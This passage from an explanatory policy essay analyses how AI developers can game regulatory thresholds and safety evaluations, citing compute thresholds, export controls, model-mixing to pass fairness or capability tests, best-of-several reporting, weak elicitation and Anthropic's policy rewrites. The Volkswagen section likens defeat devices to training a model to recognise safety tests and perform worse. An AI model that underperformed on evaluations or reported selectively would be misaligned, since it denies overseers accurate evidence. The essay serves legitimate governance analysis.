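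Bevan and Hood can't accurately estimate how common this gaming was, because nobody systematically audited the data. Most of the evidence came from particular inquiries and anecdotes. When the Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts, it found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed. They suspect that ministers had little wish to look harder, because an audit might have undermined good news.

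A known line is least useful against someone who is deliberately hiding something. The English doctor Harold Shipman killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, and a later analysis found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that the monitoring would have worked if he had known about it. He seems to have been able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion, so he would probably have kept the number of deaths just below the level that set off an alarm.

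### One target for all, or one each

A setter could prevent coasting by giving each organisation its own target. Suppose one ambulance trust reaches 60% of urgent calls in time and another reaches 85%. Under a common target of 75%, the weak trust must gain 15 points, while the strong one can lose 10 without penalty. If each trust must instead beat its own last result by two points, the targets become 62% and 87%, and both must improve. But both trusts now know that a better result this year will raise their target for the next.

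This is Bevan and Hood's trade-off between threshold and ratchet effects, and the NHS suffered from both. They cite Goddard and colleagues, who found clear ratchet effects in health care cost targets in the 1990s.

The trade-off remains if next year's target is set halfway between 75% and the trust's last result. The strong trust starts with a target of 80%. If it only just meets its target each year, its results fall to 80%, then 77.5%, then 76.25%, and end up close to 75%. A trust that beats its target by 4 points one year faces a target the next year that is 2 points higher than if it had only just met it.

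### A line measured in operations

The best-known fixed line in AI regulation is the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations used in training. A developer whose model exceeds it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

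Nobody reads this number off a meter. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose how to estimate it and describe two common methods. One is to multiply four things: the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of it, will pass 10²⁵ after about 29 days. The other method, which suits many large language models, is

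training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. With 24 trillion tokens it would be just over.

Computing power is easier to check than capability, but the developer still knows things that outsiders don't. Suppose an outsider knows that a company ran those 10,000 chips for 35 days. At 40% of peak speed the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁵, and at 30% it is about 9 × 10²⁴, so whether the duties apply depends on a percentage that only the company knows. The guidelines also accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 9.9 × 10²⁴ could be acting properly even if the true total was nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵. The developer must use its best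 judgement and document its assumptions, so it may not just pick the lowest defensible number, but an outsider would struggle to catch a developer that did.

Developers must make the estimate before the main training run. If it exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, they must keep tracking the total during training. This gives the regulator early warning, but it also lets a developer who knows the threshold plan a run that stays below it before spending the money. The leading developers' main models passed 10²⁵ long ago, so the temptation to do this is greatest for companies somewhat behind them.

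A developer can't restart the count by dividing its training into stages, because the Commission treats everything done to a model after the start of its main training run as work on the same model. But capability can still rise without adding much to the total. Experiments from which researchers learn to train more efficiently don't count, even though the next model benefits from them. When a developer uses one model to teach another, which is called distillation, the training of the first model doesn't count toward the second's total either. If a developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ operations training a large model and then 4 × 10²⁴ teaching a smaller one, including those used to generate private examples for it, the smaller model's total is 4 × 10²⁴. Letting a finished model reason for longer about each question also adds nothing, because that computation happens after training.

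The European Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy" for capability and doesn't rely on the threshold alone. According to its *General FAQ*, it can designate a model below the line as a systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer above the line can also argue that its model should be exempt from the duties because it falls short of the most advanced models. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the guidelines ask it to include benchmark results. A developer seeking an exemption therefore has a new reason to want low scores and will hardly want to find out how much better its model could do. The Commission can withdraw the exemption if it later learns that the information was substantially incomplete or misleading.

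A separate threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. They take on a provider's duties, for the modification only, if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes this as an indicative criterion that applies only to these downstream companies. Because the threshold is a fraction, the allowance grows with the computation used for the original. A company modifying a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations can use up to 10²⁵ without taking on these duties, or ten times as many if the original took ten times as many.

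Often the modifier won't know how much computation the original model took. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide from another law firm, Freshfields, says the modifier's allowance should then be a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original carries systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. A model that carries systemic risk because of its computation must have used more than 10²⁵ operations, so the default gives the modifier the smallest allowance it could have had. Unlike in most of the cases so far, not knowing makes the rule stricter, so a modifier that wants a larger allowance has to find out the true figure.

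The threshold of 10²⁵ has not changed as the industry has advanced. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) called it outdated in April and expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so, though a review was among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

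### Chips built to fit the rule

American export controls show how companies respond to a public technical limit when the product is worth billions. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that met or exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The speed limit was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the speed of Nvidia's A100 chip. Nvidia soon introduced the A800 for the Chinese market, with the same processing power but a speed of 400 gigabytes per second.

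A year later the government dropped the limit on links and tightened the limit on processing, with a lower tier that began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. The new rule didn't limit memory, and the H20 had more and faster memory than the standard H100, so it was well suited to running finished models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

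This is bunching without much hidden information. Nvidia published the specifications, and anyone who bought a chip could measure it. The government could see what the company was doing and that it was legal, so auditing the reports would have achieved nothing. It lacked a measure that tracked its real concern, the chips' usefulness for advanced AI. A regulator that relies on capability tests may have the same problem and also receive reports it can't be sure are accurate.

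### Which lines can test results enforce?

A regulator that can only test a model from outside faces a further limit on the rules it can enforce. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when such a regulator can achieve what they call a perfect market outcome, in which all providers with compliant models enter the market and all those with non-compliant models choose to stay out.

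Under this mechanism, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn, depending on how its model does in tests. On average, at least one licence should bring in more than the fee for a provider with a compliant model, but none should for a provider with a failing one.

Suppose the fee is 15 and the most anyone can earn is 250, as in one of their experiments. The simplest licence pays 250 to a provider whose model passes a test and nothing otherwise. If a bad model passes by luck 6% of the time, its provider expects to earn 15, which only covers the fee. A provider whose model passes half the time expects 125 and enters. Providers who know their models are bad have no reason to apply, so the regulator doesn't have to be certain about any individual model.

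The fee divided by the maximum earnings gives the highest tolerable rate of lucky passes. In a market worth 10 billion dollars, a fee of 10 million would require a test that models that should fail pass no more than once in a thousand attempts. The calculation also assumes that one fee buys one attempt. If a provider could privately run a test with a 6% pass rate ten times and submit the best result, it would succeed about 46% of the time.

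Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists if and only if the set of failing results is convex and closed. The set is convex if any random mixture of failing models also fails. It is closed, roughly, if it includes its boundary, so that a model exactly on the line fails.

The first condition is needed because a provider that owns two models can send each request to one of them at random, and its expected earnings are then an average of what the two models would earn separately. If neither model can expect more than 15 from any licence, the mixture can't either. So if the rule fails both models but counts the mixture as compliant, any licence on which the mixture expects to earn 16 must give at least one of the failing models 16 or more, and that model's provider will enter too. The regulator must therefore either keep out a compliant provider or let in a non-compliant one.

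A rule that compares a score with a threshold meets the condition exactly when no mixture of two models can score higher than the better of the two. A mixture can't beat the better model on average accuracy, so a minimum average is enforceable, but it can on accuracy for the worst-served group. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time for group A and 65% for group B, and a second model has the reverse scores. If the rule requires more than 75% for the worse-served group, both models fail. A provider that chooses between them by coin toss for each request scores 80% for both groups and passes.

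The same difficulty arises with any checklist that requires a model to pass every item. Each item may be enforceable on its own, but a provider can mix failing models so that one makes up for another's weakness. Many safety frameworks have this form, with separate limits for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem, but both have drawbacks. The regulator could replace the rule with a weighted average across the groups. But if the groups are the same size and the minimum average is 75%, the model that scores 95% and 65% now passes by itself with an average of 80%, so the rule no longer protects group B. Or the regulator could refuse every result that some mixture of failing models could produce. A model that scores 100% and 75% fails the original rule, and so does its mirror image, but an even mixture of the two scores 87.5% for both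 groups. A provider would therefore need an average above 87.5% to be sure of entry, and an ordinary model that scored 85% for both groups would have to stay out.

The second approach worked in their experiments. In one, the regulator banned three patterns of results, and a provider mixed them evenly to create a fourth. The regulator granted a licence when it compared the mixture with each banned pattern separately, but not when it tested against all possible mixtures. In another, two models had to tell land birds from water birds. One had learned to rely on the photograph's background, and the regulator defined the failing set as mixtures of that model with random guessing. Given enough test photographs, the better model's licence grew to the maximum of 250, and the other never earned back its fee of 15.

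The theorem doesn't rule out enforcement by other means. A regulator with access to the provider's systems could see that there were two models and test each one. The theorem also assumes that providers know how good their own models are and that the test results come from the service they sell, but a dishonest provider could submit results from a different one.

If the provider really tosses a coin for every request, people in both groups get correct answers 80% of the time. The floor was presumably there to prevent either group from getting much worse service than that, so its purpose has been met. Singh and colleagues still treat the coin toss as a way around the rule, since the provider passes "without genuinely improving their underlying models". A provider that can tell which group a request comes from could give both groups correct answers 95% of the time by sending each request to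 the model that suits that group, although the law may not allow it to sort people in this way.

It is harder to call this compliance if the provider tosses the coin less often. If it tosses once per customer, half the people in each group get the 65% service every time, and if it tosses only once, before launch, one entire group does. All three arrangements have the same expected scores, so a sensible rule would require the average to hold for each person over repeated use.

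With dangerous capabilities, even using a coin toss to pick the model for each request looks like evasion. Suppose a rule forbids models that solve more than 50 of 100 hacking tasks or more than 50 of 100 biology tasks. One model solves 60 hacking tasks and 20 biology tasks, and another does the reverse. A system that tosses a coin between them solves 40 in each area on average and passes. But an attacker doesn't need the right answer every time, and can resend a request until the stronger model handles it. The attacker can then get at least 60 tasks solved in either area, which is over the limit. A test that gave the system several attempts at each task would show this.

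## How can a developer shape the evidence without lying?

The developer usually decides most details of a test, including how many attempts a model gets at each task. Each decision can change the score, and a developer can describe them all accurately and still publish a misleading number. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall look for precedents in the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. The practices they describe include influencing which research takes place and how, and controlling which results other people see.

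### Before the first result

A developer can avoid a bad result by not running the test. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compared nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. Five published details of how they had tested their flagship models for biological and chemical danger. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral mentioned no such tests, and Z.ai gave no details. Z.ai did report that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on a hacking test that involves finding flaws in real software, but it presented the score as a measure of performance rather than risk.

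The format of a test can affect whether it shows progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later required both models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, so there is no sign that OpenAI chose the format to mislead. But a developer that had both versions could choose the one that showed no progress.

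A developer can also make a model look weaker by eliciting its abilities poorly. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI models, tracks eight testing conditions, including how long the model may think, which tools it has and how the tester words the prompt. Academics have little to gain from making a model look weak, so a poorly elicited result is not proof of bad faith, and a developer that elicits poorly on purpose has a plausible excuse.

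Some developers admit that their tests may understate what a model can do. OpenAI wrote in its o3 report that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". Meta ran its sensitive biology tests on Muse Spark without external tools, and the Future of Life Institute records the results as a lower bound. The caveat is honest, but readers can't tell from it how far above the bound the model might be. That uncertainty didn't affect Meta's classification, because Meta judged that the model without safeguards met its high-risk threshold anyway.

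The developer also chooses which version of the model to test. Suppose a model could answer 60 of 100 dangerous questions but has learned to refuse 20 of those 60. It scores 40, but someone who gets around the refusals can get all 60 answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta ran some tests on versions with the refusals removed or reduced. The developer can also change the model between testing and release. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the version that had gone through the final round of safety tests, while Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro afterwards and described the changes.

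The developer can also limit how much time evaluators have. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. On fixed sets of questions, the model beat every human expert score. SecureBio called the results on longer practical tasks strong but less conclusive. A week is probably enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to build better tools for the model and try again.

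A developer can also choose the rule for counting a success. On one set of hacking challenges, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 credit for a task if any of 12 attempts succeeded, but on another test in the same report it counted single attempts. A task that a model solves one time in ten counts as solved about 72% of the time under the first rule and 10% under the second.

### One model, ten runs

Suppose a model averages 52 on a test of dangerous capability and the limit is 50. Its scores across runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. The model is over the limit, but a single run will fall below 50 about 31% of the time. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance that at least one run falls below 50 is 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or about 97.5%. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 46.

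| What the developer reports | Chance that it is below 50 |
|---|---|
| The only run | 31% |
| The average of ten runs | 6% |
| The lowest of ten runs | 97.5% |
| The last run, after repeating the test until one falls below 50 | 100% |

The last method takes just over three runs on average, and it can happen without anyone planning it. An engineer who sees a 53 may suspect a software fault, change something trivial and run the test again, but has no reason to look for a fault after seeing a 47. If the company then publishes the 47, it can truthfully say that it ran the standard test on the finished model and that this was the score.

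A developer that publishes all ten runs can still choose how to word the result. If the runs average 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49.5 to 54.5, the developer could write that it found no statistically significant evidence that the model exceeds the threshold of 50, or that the model probably exceeds it. Both statements are true, and a threshold stated only as a number does not specify whether such an uncertain result counts as a pass or a fail.

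In at least two recent cases, companies with such doubts chose the more cautious option. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed the company's threshold for helping to make known biological and chemical weapons, and concluded that the model needed the stronger protections. Meta classified Muse Spark as high-risk because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to one of the threats the company had identified.

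Readers often can't tell how close a result is because testers leave out the uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The best evidence of selective publication in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where developers want high scores. Users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A lead of 100 points means voters should prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time.

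In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many versions privately and published the score of only one. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google, but none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

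They also tried the method themselves. They submitted two copies of a model without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can discard the lower-scoring copy benefits from noise. If the margins of error of about 20 points are 95% intervals, the best of ten identical copies would gain around 16 points by luck alone.

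A stronger part of Arena's reply is that a lucky score doesn't last, because Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release and the new votes pull the score back towards the truth. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero after that. It also pointed out that the paper's simulated gains depend on how much spread the researchers assumed in the variants' scores. The paper is also inconsistent about those gains, giving about 100 points for ten variants in its summary but about 50 points for 20 in its detailed account.

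Arena said that its policy, published in March 2024, lets any provider test as many variants as capacity allows. It also said that in 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which the paper discloses is a competitor on the leaderboard. The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's first public response had skipped the main point, that companies could pick the best of dozens of scores and leave the rest unpublished. Arena later promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

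Some of the 38-point gap between the two different versions may be real. Arena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model, and the same could be true of a safety limit. A developer that tests ten candidate models and releases the one with the lowest danger score may have chosen a safer model or a lucky run. Testing the chosen model again would help to tell which. In the example above, where all ten runs came from one model, a second set of runs would average 52 again.

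### Effort moves to what counts

Companies can also train a model for the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed training budget and varied how much of the material came from Chatbot Arena. With no Arena data, a model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena's leaderboard. When Arena data made up 70% of the material, it won 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that the result doesn't show a model would gain as much on the leaderboard itself, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

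Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewards have this effect. Their example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may work harder on the basic skills in the test and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which nobody measures. In their model, an agent divides effort between tasks, and the principal can attach a reward only to what it observes. With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best reward for each unit of the measured task is

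α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + R).

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The number k is how much effort the agent drops on the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. R grows with the noise in the measurement and with the agent's dislike of risk, and is zero if the measure is exact.

Suppose a regulator rewards a developer for doing well on a published misuse test. Each unit of work on the test is worth 3 million dollars to the public, and each unit spent looking for new kinds of misuse is worth 4 million. If each extra unit on the test takes half a unit from the search, and the test measures the work exactly, the best reward per unit is 3 − 0.5 × 4, or 1 million dollars. A regulator that ignored the search would offer 3 million. If each extra unit on the test took three quarters of a unit from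 the search, the best reward would be zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the principal should pay a fixed wage with no bonus if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and the agent can shift attention freely between tasks. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, since the builder would hurry and neglect the details. The result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom think is realistic.

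A safety regulator can't easily follow this advice, because permission to release a model is itself a large reward for a good score. It may be more practical to follow another of their suggestions, that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could have one team raise scores on the standard tests and pay a second team a fixed salary to look for dangers that those tests miss.

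### What developers leave out of their reports

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. They measured them against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, which some of the researchers had helped to write. For most tests, two analysts judged each criterion separately before the group settled disagreements. The researchers also invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the results.

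Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met. No report met the other seven. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Without such a statement, a developer can decide what a score means after seeing it.

A report can also leave out the comparison that gives a score its meaning. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

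Many of these gaps have innocent explanations. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may leave out details of elicitation because the details could help attackers or have commercial value. They recommend that such companies give the full details to an independent third party, which can then publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice. In the same o3 report, OpenAI disclosed that it had changed the format of another biology test, so its record on disclosure is mixed.

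A year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found large gaps. They concluded that no company had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people carry out dangerous work, although the institute's own evidence on Google includes preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI was the only developer to explain how its outside tests related to internal use. It disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and so drew a criticism that less open rivals avoided.

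It is unclear whether reporting is improving. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had become more detailed, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found a decline. It also notes that companies often mention outside testers but say little about their methods.

### Should outsiders treat silence as bad news?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that companies would reveal what they know without any law forcing them to. Suppose five developers have filters that stop 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% of attacks. Each can prove its own figure, and customers know the five figures but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes their figure, customers assume that every filter stops the average, 85%. The developers at 95% and 90% therefore publish. The average among those still silent is now 80%, so the developer at 85% publishes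 too. That leaves an average of 77.5%, so the developer at 80% also publishes. Customers can then work out that the only silent developer has the worst filter.

The argument depends on three assumptions: developers can't lie, publishing costs nothing, and customers know each developer has a result. In 1985, Ronald Dye showed what happens when customers don't know whether a developer has a result. If five more developers have the same range of filters but have never measured them, they have no figure to publish, and customers can't distinguish them from developers withholding a bad one. If the developers at 80% and 75% also stay silent, the average filter in the silent group stops about 83% of attacks, so both do better by staying silent than by publishing. The developer at 85% still does better by publishing, so the process stops there.

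AI customers and regulators are mostly in the position Dye describes. When a company doesn't mention a test for biological danger, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the test or disliked the result. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that publishing details of internal security could create risks, and that developers may also hold back stress tests that expose weak safeguards.

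Even expert audiences don't always assume the worst when a company discloses little. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral an F for risk assessment, which is how Grossman and Milgrom would expect an audience to treat silence. But on the treatment of whistleblowers, where several companies had published little, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation.

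Assuming that every developer that stays silent has something to hide would also lead to mistakes. For the December 2025 transparency index from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, seven companies submitted reports, and CRFM prepared reports itself for six others, including Anthropic. Yet Anthropic ranks first in the Future of Life Institute's index, including for information sharing.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

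Requiring developers to publish every result, the obvious remedy, can reduce testing, as Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985. Without such a law, a developer that hasn't tested its filter can't prove that it hasn't, and customers may suspect it of hiding a bad result. If the test is cheap, the developer runs it to remove that suspicion. With the law, customers who trust developers to obey it can infer that a filter with no published result wasn't tested. They then assume that the filter is average, which is 85% in the example. Testing would also give the developer 85% on average, but it would have to pay for the test, so it has no reason to run one.

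In related work on product risks, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found in 2012 that compulsory disclosure is better once companies have the information, but voluntary disclosure leads them to gather more of it, so either rule can be better overall. Suppose a test costs a developer 1 million dollars and is equally likely to bring good or bad news. Publishing good news earns the developer 6 million, and publishing bad news costs it 6 million. If it must publish either way, testing loses 1 million on average. If it may keep bad news to itself, and customers don't punish silence, testing earns 2 million on average. The public then hears only good news, but the developer learns about the problem and can fix it.

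California's Senate Bill 53 may give developers an incentive to test less. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, and of their results. A developer that writes fewer tests into its framework will have less to publish. The European code goes further by requiring evaluations, some of them open-ended, as part of its state-of-the-art duty. Ezell and Bucknall also include compulsory experiments among their policy options. A duty to test prevents developers from skipping tests altogether, but it is much harder to write a rule for how thorough the tests must be.

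Deliberate ignorance can also become a habit that nobody chose. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara on how Japan governed nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Juraku and Sugawara found that "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge let serious safety problems persist while operators complied with formal procedures.

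### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen deceived regulators outright about its diesel cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

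The laboratory readings were accurate, in that the cars did emit so little pollution on the test bench. Volkswagen deceived regulators by building cars that behaved differently under test and hiding this from them. When researchers measured high emissions on the road in 2014, the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the truth only after regulators made clear that they would not approve the next year's models without a proper explanation. An AI developer would do something similar if it trained a model to recognise a safety test and perform worse on it. By contrast, a developer that runs ten tests honestly and publishes only the lowest score has altered neither the model nor the data.

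That also makes selective reporting harder to catch. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars in conditions the company didn't control, and the fortyfold difference they found was too large to be measurement error. An outsider who reran the test once on the model that averages 52 would probably get a higher score than the published 46. But two runs of that test on the same model differ by six points or more about 29% of the time, so the higher score wouldn't prove that the developer had left anything out.

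## Have AI developers loosened their thresholds as their models reached them?

A company that judges its own model against its own threshold can respond to a bad result by strengthening its safeguards, holding the model back or rewriting the threshold. Outsiders can check a rewrite more easily than most of what happens inside a company, because they can compare the old text with the new one and ask what the company's models could do at the time.

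Anthropic has the fullest public record. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a changelog that covers nine versions since September 2023. The table below lists the main changes from that changelog and one change from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Date | Earlier rule | Later rule | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Test again after three months of improvements to a model | Test again after six months | The latest tests had finished three days late |
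| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion is a risk with its own thresholds | Other company policies cover persuasion | OpenAI's announcement gave no rating for its current models |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | Anthropic activated this security standard the same month |
| February 2026, Anthropic | No training or release without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay only in two situations | Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job |
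| May 2026, Anthropic | Novel-weapons threshold: the model significantly helps an expert-backed team | The model can stand in for a scarce specialist | Quick tests could no longer show that biological risk was low |
| April to July 2026, Anthropic | AI-research threshold: the model could fit two years of progress into one | Stricter conditions on what counts as doubling the pace | Claude was taking on a growing share of Anthropic's own research |

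### Safeguards and the pledge to pause

The October 2024 change followed a breach of the old rule. Anthropic said the three extra days had let its staff get more out of the model, and that a longer interval would prevent rushed testing. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. In another area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required, and the new version dropped the fixed margin. Relaxing rules it had just broken looks bad, but Anthropic reported the breaches itself, and hurried tests probably are more likely to miss dangerous abilities. The new version also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for AI research.

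The change of May 2025 is harder to defend. At the time, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model needed the stricter set, ASL-3, once it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. On 14 May Anthropic narrowed the security half of ASL-3, and that month it activated ASL-3 for the first time. It justified the narrowing by arguing that the weapons threat requires many people to get hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by one of the few employees who could manage it.

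This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it set out which attackers the standard covered. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know whether Anthropic's security met the older wording on 13 May 2025. If it did, the change made no difference to the models' release. If it didn't, Anthropic would have had to delay the models or break its own rule without the change.

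The revision of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

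Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race in which one competitor is careless.

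A close race is also the most likely situation. Amodei says in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. In a race that close, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that no other company was about to catch up.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections but loosened its commitments for future models. For example, Anthropic now recommends that the industry defend models against theft by well-resourced attackers, instead of committing to do so itself.

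When Anthropic announced the rewrite in February 2026, it gave three reasons: its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements without government help. It added that it could have defined the higher safeguard levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That kind of loosening would also have been harder for outsiders to notice than an announced rewrite.

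People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise it and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the policy had read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

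Both sides can be right about the text, because a company can reserve the right to change a rule and still lead people to rely on it. The warning that the rule might change did little to help anyone who planned around the pause unless they knew how likely Anthropic was to change it.

### Redefining a threshold

Anthropic's new weapons threshold is stricter in one way and looser in another. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped a team to make weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, which is stricter. But the model must now be able to substitute for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, which is looser. Suppose a model halves the time such a team needs to make a weapon that could do damage far beyond that of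 COVID-19, but the team still can't succeed without the specialist. The model would have crossed version 3.0's threshold but wouldn't cross the new one.

Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research more than once. In March 2025 it divided the threshold into two levels, one for a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work and another for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but wrote that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect two weeks later, dropped the lower level.

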